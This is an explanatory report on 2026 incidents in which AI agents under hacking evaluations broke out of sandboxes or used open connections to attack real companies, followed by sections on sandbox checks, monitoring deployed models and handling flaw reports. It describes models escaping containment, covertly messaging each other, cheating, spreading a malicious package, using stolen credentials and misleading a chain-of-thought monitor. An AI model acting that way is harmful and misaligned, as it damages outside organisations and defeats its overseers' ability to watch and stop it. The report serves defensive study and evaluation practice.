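The toxicologist's agreement forbids tests on real customers, real orders or anyone else's systems. She can easily comply because she only types questions into an assistant. A test in which an AI agent is asked to break into computers is much harder to contain.

The usual test of hacking ability is a *capture-the-flag* exercise. Testers hide secret information on a machine and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. The exercise takes place in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with a fictional target. Testers often switch off the released product's hacking filters to measure the model's full ability, and they may repeat the exercise thousands of times. If the sandbox has a gap, a model that nobody has fully assessed can reach the internet with instructions to attack and fewer safeguards than usual. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta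 and Google confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

### How an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 very difficult hacking tasks. The tests ran in OpenAI's own research environment, in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service.

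OpenAI had missed some warnings. During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on the same service. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. The managers who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know about the messages. Engineers rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

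On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to their tasks. They then ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first announcement to add that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, after the agents had turned to its research systems, and its staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

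OpenAI already automatically monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident.

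### Incidents in outside test environments

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in exercises built by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several laboratories. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing.

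In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after recognising that the target was real.

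Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that is investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's models had also run in Irregular's environment with the internet connection open. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them had broken into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Meta confirmed a case the next day. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an error by Meta's testing partner had given a model internet access, and Meta said the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, much as in the earlier cases.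 Google later confirmed a case too, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off-limits, but did not specify how agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used an exposed credential and opened accounts with outside services, among other things. The rest involved another laboratory's models.

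The table gives the dates for the cases with the fullest public accounts.

| Case | Activity | Discovery | Notification | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Break-in on 11 July | By Hugging Face by 16 July; by OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one organisation at first | 30 July |
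| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By the time of disclosure | 9 September |
| AISI's test | Test began on 25 July | 28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |

Most of the delay came before the incidents were discovered. Anthropic published its first report six days after finding the incidents, but the earliest was about three months old by then. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI found its problem within three days because its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. Monitoring the tests as they ran would therefore have helped the affected companies much more than faster announcements.

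### Faults in the set-up and in the models

The connection was already open in Irregular's tests, so the models did not need to escape. Anthropic's July report therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Anthropic revised that judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It concluded that its models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, which it calls biased reasoning. It also concluded that they had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, which it calls recklessness.

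The best evidence comes from reruns of the Mythos 5 transcript, in which researchers restarted the model at chosen points and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly but usually did not do so during the task.

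In most reruns, the research model continued its attack, so its original decision to stop, which had given Anthropic some comfort in July, may have been luck. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, which suggests that clear limits in the instructions would have helped.

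Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four incidents. The main set-up faults were an open connection, no stated limits on where to look, a fictional name that matched a real one, and too little live monitoring.

OpenAI's case is harder to blame on a simple mistake, because the company had isolated and tested its sandbox before the models found unknown flaws in it. But OpenAI still contributed to the incident by missing the warnings, leaving the monitors off and using tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

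The models' behaviour mattered too. OpenAI found that they cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from other agents. Some agents read the same messages but refused to join in, so the environment alone does not explain what the others did. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but hacking tests often remove those protections.

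Better training seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the exercise was a simulation and the models' output identified it as one before they acted. Testers should still plan for a model that will use any gap it finds.

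### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. When it restarted them, it added a live monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it has asked every partner testing unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state the limits in every prompt and monitor each run live.

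OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. If the alert was in the most severe category, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation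 of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind three layers of isolation, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI continually tests those layers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them. This testing seems worthwhile, since the findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

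According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output stops if the system itself goes down. The system works on the computers that run the models, so it does not rely on researchers to build a stop function into each program. That deals with a weakness like the one in September. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the model, so a faster switch would have made no difference during the eight days OpenAI took to notice the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The more important change is probably that OpenAI now monitors all use of its frontier models in research and automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet.

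### Checks before a test

Before each evaluation, testers should first check that the test environment is isolated by trying to connect to the outside from inside the sandbox. A record without incidents is weak evidence that the environment is isolated. Of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, six ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of producing a break-in. The actual risk was concentrated in a few exercises, so a trial that left those out would have produced none.

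Testers should also search for real companies and websites with the same names as their fictional ones. Anthropic advises partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also tells them to confirm that each task has a solution. The model needs a permitted way to give up, because the January incident followed a failed attempt to abort.

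Instructions should name the permitted targets and actions, and give limits as orders rather than statements of fact. The order "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and a model may then infer that anything it can reach is part of the simulation.

One named person should have the authority to stop the test without asking anyone else. Anthropic's runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so that person will need a deputy overnight. They should try the stop procedure before the test begins, because an automatic shutdown that nobody has tried may fail, as OpenAI's did.

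A person, or an automatic monitor that can alert one, must watch the test while it runs. Monitoring should cover the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Anthropic found that a new monitor based on the chain of thought would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's written argument that nothing around it was real. A simple alarm for any connection to an unapproved address doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so an argument like that wouldn't stop it from going off.

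The testers also need a contact person whom anyone affected by the test can reach, and logs detailed enough to show whom the model reached and what it took. A company that finds an intruder should be able to learn quickly that it came from a test and ask for a list of the stolen credentials. The contact person should know which authorities to notify and how soon. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but that the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

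Finally, the contract should assign each of these jobs, especially where a laboratory writes the instructions and another firm runs the environment. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is useful for finding faults, but it does not determine who pays when an outsider has to rebuild a server. The contract should specify that before the test, particularly while lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests, a question at issue in the EU's inquiries into the incidents.

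The pharmacy's software firm needs similar safeguards on a smaller scale. Before its red team plants malicious instructions in a product leaflet, the firm should connect the assistant to a copy of the ordering system that uses invented customers. It should then place a test order and confirm that it doesn't reach the warehouse.

### What safer tests cost

Isolation makes a hacking test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look up documentation, so a model that fails offline might succeed with a connection. The model may also recognise a test more easily in an artificial environment. If a laboratory underestimates a model as a result, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and outsiders could suffer more harm than a careful online test would have caused.

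Testers can recover some realism by putting copies of websites and software libraries inside the sandbox. They can also leave the model free to attack the fictional target while a separate monitor blocks anything aimed elsewhere, which limits the damage without hiding what the model can do. If testers clearly instruct the model to stay within the limits, they learn less about what it would do without that reminder. They therefore need separate tests with and without the reminder, and the test without it should have no route to a real system.

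If a test needs the internet, under Anthropic's practices the laboratory and the evaluator should first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its limits. This condition is sensible, but it is hard to prove in advance that it has been met. AISI's monitoring worked well by that summer's standards, but its agents still had up to three days on the live internet before anyone noticed.

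The precautions also take time and money. OpenAI says its measures required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. A small evaluator may not be able to afford a second sandbox and overnight monitoring staff, so strict rules could leave outside testing to a few large firms. Laboratories could spare evaluators some of the expense by lending them a sandbox that has already passed its checks. The evaluator should still be able to inspect the sandbox and choose the tasks, or the laboratory would have too much control over a test of its own model.

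## Monitoring a model in use

Unlike sandbox testing, monitoring covers an AI system's interactions with real people. A company can learn things from their questions and orders that no test would have revealed. But it has to find the few conversations that matter among many ordinary ones, often without knowing the right answer to a customer's question, and without intruding on customers' privacy more than necessary.

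For each risk, a monitoring plan should specify what to measure, where the data comes from, who reviews it and how often, and what result requires action. The last item is easy to leave out. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides steady service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including whether the output is clear and of good quality. Security monitoring checks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects on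 people.

The table applies the categories to the pharmacy assistant. It assumes that the assistant now only drafts answers about combining medicines and that a pharmacist approves or corrects each draft before the customer sees it. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Category | Indicator | Source | Who looks, and how often | Result that demands action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Unsafe or incomplete answers in 200 random conversations | Conversation logs | A pharmacist, every Monday | Six or more |
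| Operations | Share of requests that fail or take over ten seconds | Server logs | An automatic alarm, which calls an engineer | Over 2% for 15 minutes |
| Human factors | Share of drafts that pharmacists correct | Approval screen | The firm's product manager, monthly | A fall to half the usual share |
| Security | Orders changed without the customer's confirmation | Ordering system, matched with conversations | An automatic check on every order | A single case |
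| Compliance | Share of conversations that open with a notice that the customer is talking to an AI system | Conversation logs | An automatic check, daily | Anything below 100% |
| Large-scale impacts | Reports of harm per 100,000 conversations, by language, across all the firm's clients | Complaints and incident reports | The firm's safety lead, quarterly | One language at twice the average |

A threshold should be high enough that it is rarely reached by chance. If 1% of answers were unsafe or incomplete when the assistant was working normally, the pharmacist would expect two in a weekly sample of 200. Six or more would occur by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, or roughly once every 14 months. If the true rate tripled to 3%, the pharmacist would have a 56% chance of seeing six or more in any one week and an 80% chance within two weeks. Reading 200 conversations at two minutes each takes almost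 seven hours, most of a working day, yet the sample is far too small to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

The human factors indicator is harder to interpret. Pharmacists may correct fewer drafts because the drafts have improved, or because the pharmacists have stopped reading them. The product manager should therefore compare this indicator with the Monday count. If the drafts in the sample are as bad as before but corrections have halved, the pharmacists are probably checking less carefully. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes similar measures for AI agents, including how often an agent passes a decision to a person and how often that person overrules it.

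NIST found a wider range of obstacles in human factors than in any other category. Human factors also came up proportionately more often in the workshops than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

A single deployer may not see large-scale effects. A pharmacy chain that receives one report of harm from a Polish-speaking customer can't tell whether the harm was due to chance. There might be ten such reports across the software firm's clients, but the firm can only count them if its contracts require clients to pass them on.

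Whether monitoring must be continuous depends mainly on how quickly a fault can hurt someone and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong order may leave the warehouse within the hour, so orders need an immediate, automatic check. Checks for a gradual decline in the quality of answers can usually wait a few days, unless the firm has just changed the model.

### The EU Code's eleven methods

Providers that have signed the EU Code must monitor for a narrower purpose, which is to gather information on whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether their Model Report needs an update. If a provider runs products built on its own model, such as a chat app, it must monitor the model there too. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's text lists eleven example methods, which fall into four groups. Providers must take them into account but need not use them all.

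Five of the methods rely on people reporting problems: feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, forms for serious incidents, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) and regular conversations with people the model affects. These can reveal harm that never appears in a log, such as a customer falling ill after closing the chat. But they don't reliably show how often something goes wrong. One participant told NIST that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and others may not know that they can report a problem. A firm should investigate even a single detailed complaint, but it shouldn't treat a month without complaints as proof that the model is safe.

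Three methods use the provider's own records. The first is to analyse logs and metadata in ways that protect privacy. Metadata is information about a conversation other than its content, such as its time, length and account. If 400 new accounts all send messages of the same length in the same minute, a program is probably running them. The second is to collect information about users who break the rules and what happened as a result. The third is to monitor what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought. AISI reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal, so providers also need to monitor what models do.

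The provider can also watch public sources, including software repositories, known malware, forums and social media. A jailbreak may appear on a forum days before many people use it, which gives the provider some time to respond. But people who misuse a model successfully have little reason to publicize it.

The remaining two methods involve research with outsiders. The provider can support scientific studies of its model, or set up community evaluations and public leaderboards. It must in any case give independent evaluators access to the model, but researchers can't learn from that access how the public uses it. Only the provider has that information, and most of it is private. Anthropic has tried to protect users' privacy with a tool that summarises conversations so that researchers never have to read them.

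### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original version of the tool, which Anthropic built to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to look for. It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. A program records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
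2. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The tool sorts thousands of clusters under a few dozen broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map, which they can colour by, for example, the share of requests that Claude refused.

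If the pharmacy's software firm used such a tool, the tool might reduce a mother's message about her son's fever to "asks about the dose of a children's medicine". Analysts would see only the number of conversations in that cluster and what they had in common.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude is instructed to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. The tool discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. In another test, Clio put 94% of almost 20,000 invented conversations into the right broad categories.

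Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a service with 10 million conversations a day could analyse all of them for about $4,900 a day, or $1.8 million a year. A large laboratory could afford that, though a sample is enough for most questions.

When Anthropic's safety staff use the tool, they switch off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. They can also trace results back to accounts, so only a small number of authorised people may see the results. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), this use of the tool helped the company find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were sending similarly structured prompts. A person reviewed the accounts before Anthropic removed them, because the company does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

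The tool can also help check other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how worrying each conversation was, then compared the scores with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. They had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it.

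### Anthropic Insights and its blind spots

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and described a pilot in which outsiders used it. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only clusters and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say over the findings (Anthropic, 2026).

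The Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), measured human factors such as a task's stakes and how much control the person kept. In more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. This is evidence that people rely on a chatbot for serious matters, but the study can't establish whether they checked the answer with a lawyer or doctor afterwards, because the tool analyzes only the conversation.

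Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially (*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). The audit is reassuring about this release, but it doesn't settle whether such summaries are safe in general. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from them.

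Dropping small clusters protects individuals' privacy but also hides rare events. If 100 of 10 million conversations were harmful, a random sample of 250,000 would contain two or three of them. A tool that drops clusters with fewer than, say, 50 conversations would never show them. Finding nothing alarming is therefore weak evidence against rare but serious misuse.

The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report problems that are not there. If researchers ask it to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial, unless "nothing notable" is among the permitted answers. The instructions for describing clusters favour spelling out possible harm, so ordinary legal guidance may end up under the heading "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends sorting conversations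 into fixed categories instead.

In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. Those tests covered only the topic of a conversation, so the figure does not measure how well Claude judges a user's mood or its own behaviour. Roughly 10% of conversations cover several topics but still go into a single cluster. Researchers have trouble noticing such mistakes because nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude, whose users tend to bring it less casual tasks.

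The pilot also left out business customers and anyone using Claude through its programming interface. If the pharmacy assistant ran on Claude, its conversations would not have been in the data.

### Finding a hundred harmful conversations among ten million

To catch rare misuse, a provider needs a detector that examines every conversation. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million daily conversations are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and 99,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

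At two minutes per alarm, reading a day's alarms would take over 3,300 hours, the work of more than 400 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also be reading the private conversations of almost 100,000 innocent users, and they might well overlook a real alarm after hundreds of false ones in a row.

Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught every harmful conversation, it would add only five true alarms a day, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 90,000 false ones. A provider can get a similar benefit from a second stage that re-examines only what the first has flagged. If that stage recognises 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones, the result looks like this:

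| | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95 | 99,999 | About 0.1% | 3,336 hours |
| Both stages | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 8% | 36 hours |

Five reviewers could now do the job, but the provider has to run the second stage about 100,000 times a day and misses about 15 harmful conversations instead of five. That is probably acceptable for spam, but for help with a biological weapon the provider might prefer a less strict second stage and more reviewers.

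The first stage of monitoring has to use little computation because it runs on every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies that use *probes* for this stage, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. A language model, which is slower and needs more computation, then checks only the suspicious conversations.

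The arithmetic in the table assumes the two stages make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes this point about automated security testing, using an example in which 5% of cases are real problems and a second stage raises the share of correct alarms from 14% to 57%. But the gain disappears if both stages are the same model with different instructions, because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

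Both stages might wrongly flag a crime novelist's dialogue, for instance. If the second stage passed on half of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, about 50,000 would remain. The provider should therefore test the second stage on conversations that the first has wrongly flagged, since testing it on random ones would make it look much better than it is. Giving the second stage different information, such as the account's history, also helps.

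Real rates of misuse can be as low as the one in this example. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules, based on a week's sample of 250,000. That would be about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. At this rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50,000 would produce about as many false cases as real ones, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the individual cases are checked.

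Finding out what the detector has missed is harder still. In the example, the first stage misses five harmful conversations among 9.9 million unflagged ones, so someone would have to read about two million to expect to find one. Testing the detector on known cases is more practical. AISI tested a monitor for models cheating in its evaluations by running it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

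A provider can do the same with successful attacks from its red team's log. If the detector catches 190 of 200, its true catch rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 91% and 97%. This estimate does not cover methods the red team hasn't thought of, so the provider should add new attacks to the set as it discovers them.

### A campaign that ran on stolen keys

Some misuse is hard to detect because it appears to come from honest customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one French-speaking attacker used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker got into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

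The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to bill. The attacker wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys that companies had accidentally left in them. Another part of the program spread the requests over several keys, which mixed the attacker's traffic with that of the real owners.

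Blocking suspicious new accounts would not have stopped this use of a stolen key, and a simple limit on the number of requests might not have either. If a retailer normally makes 50,000 requests a day, a thief who adds 500 raises the total by only 1%. A change in behaviour is a more useful signal, such as a retailer's key being used to generate code for breaking into websites. Anthropic says that credential theft is difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic for such abnormalities. The key's owner may also notice unfamiliar charges on the bill, but probably not before the end of the month.

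Anthropic reports that in each case it describes, it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and told authorities and industry partners where appropriate. But a month is a long time for an attacker to have access. Another group in the same report took roughly three hours to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Detection within a day would have been too late for that victim, but it could have protected later ones.

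Outsiders may have to wait longer to learn about a campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The report came out in November. Until then, other providers could look for the same methods on their own services only if someone had told them privately.

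Much of the benefit of monitoring comes from acting on the findings. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automatic safeguards and human investigation. It then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users. The weakness of this method is that a provider can learn only from the users it catches.

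### Who can see what

No organisation in the chain can see everything. The table shows the usual position, though contracts and settings can change it.

| Organisation | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that runs its own model | Requests, replies and hidden reasoning, if it keeps them | Individual customers behind a firm's account, or what they do with the answers |
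| Software firm | Conversations, filter decisions and tool use in its product | The model's internal activity, or misuse of the same model elsewhere |
| Pharmacy chain | Orders, complaints and staff habits | Why the model gave an answer, or the conversations themselves if the contract doesn't provide for access |
| Provider of downloadable weights | Public posts and what users choose to report | Use of copies that other people run |

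A provider that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't see most of the model's use. Anyone can run a copy privately or train it further to remove its refusals. One of NIST's participants called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The provider has to rely on public sources, researchers and users who volunteer information. If it publishes a corrected version, it can't make anyone install it.

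The deployer, however, may gain from having the weights. If the software firm ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it could keep complete logs, attach probes and prevent the model from changing without notice. But it would have to do the monitoring that a laboratory might otherwise do, and a small firm may not have the staff to do so.

Even a laboratory that runs its own model may agree not to store a business customer's conversations, an arrangement called zero data retention. This protects trade secrets and patients' records but also removes evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the data needed to detect misuse stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. If it works, it will give customers more control over their data,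 but investigators may depend on a customer's cooperation to follow up an alarm.

Employers have a similar conflict with their staff. Some employees use AI tools through personal accounts, which the employer can't see. Monitoring the official tools more closely could add to this problem, because staff who feel watched may move their most sensitive questions to personal accounts. *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new product for analysing employees' conversations as workplace surveillance. The pharmacy chain could reduce the risk by looking only at totals, such as how often staff check prescriptions with the assistant, and reading individual conversations only after a safety alarm.

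Privacy is one of the main barriers in Rao and colleagues' report. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of an activity can still identify someone. If the pharmacy reports a conversation about a rare disease in a village of 300 people, the software firm may be able to work out who the patient is. The pharmacy should pass on only the part of the conversation the firm needs to reproduce the fault.

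Scattered logs are another barrier. When the assistant gives a dangerous answer, the software firm may hold the customer's words, the catalogue's records may hold the outdated leaflet, and the laboratory may hold the model's reply. Each system may keep its records for a different period, and their clocks may not match. The simplest remedy is to give each conversation a random identifier that every system records, and to agree on how long to keep the logs. The firm has to do this before anything goes wrong, because it can't add an identifier to old records.

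The lack of standards that NIST's participants complained about affects buyers too. One software firm may count any missing warning as an unsafe answer, while its competitor counts only a dangerous dose, so the pharmacy chain can't compare their failure rates. Until a common standard exists, the chain can ask both firms to score the same 200 conversations under one definition. The chosen supplier should keep using that definition. If the definition has to change, the supplier should score one old sample under both versions, so that nobody mistakes a new way of counting for a change in safety.

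## Receiving flaw reports and reporting serious incidents

Customers, researchers and other companies often notice problems that a company's own monitoring misses. The company needs a way to receive reports of these problems, and it may have to pass some of them on to a regulator.

A *flaw report* describes a weakness that could cause harm, while an *incident report* describes an event that did. A student who gets the pharmacy assistant to recommend a double dose has found a flaw, even if nobody takes the tablets. If a customer takes them and ends up in hospital, that is an incident, whether or not anyone yet knows why the assistant gave the advice. Flaw reports should go to whoever can fix the weakness, but incident reports may have to reach an authority by a deadline. One email can contain both, so whoever reads the inbox should first check whether anyone has been harmed.

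### What a usable flaw report contains

Software companies have taken reports from outside security researchers for decades, but AI companies have no equally settled practice. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies that borrow heavily from software security. They are a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and protect researchers legally, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

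A good flaw report form has fields for the product and version, the date and time, the exact inputs and replies, the rule that the behaviour breaks, and who could be harmed. It should also have fields for how many times the reporter tried, whom else they have told, and when they hope to publish.

A vague report such as "Your bot gives dangerous advice" is almost useless to the software firm. It would be much more useful to report that the assistant recommended two paracetamol products together in 6 of 20 attempts on the Polish page, and to attach the wording. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since it could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, but they show that the answer was not a one-off.

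Without the count, an engineer who tries the question once and gets a safe answer might close the report as impossible to reproduce.

### Sorting and answering reports

The firm should sort reports by how bad the harm could be, how easily someone could cause it, how many people it could reach and whether it is already happening. The table shows how it might handle four messages that arrive on the same morning. The response times are illustrative.

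| Message | Type | First action | Reply within |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman writes that her father is in hospital after following the assistant's advice | Incident | Save the logs, switch off that kind of advice and check which reporting deadlines apply | One hour |
| A student can cancel other customers' orders | Flaw that is easy to exploit | Reproduce it on a test copy and suspend cancellations | One day |
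| A researcher has a jailbreak that also works on three other companies' products | Flaw shared with others | Tell the laboratory and agree on a publication date | Two days |
| A customer found the assistant rude | Complaint | Add it to the monthly count | One week |

The firm's first reply to a flaw report should give the reporter a reference number, a named contact and a date for the next message. If the firm decides not to fix a flaw, it should tell the reporter why. A researcher who hears nothing for two months may reasonably conclude that publishing is the only way to get a response.

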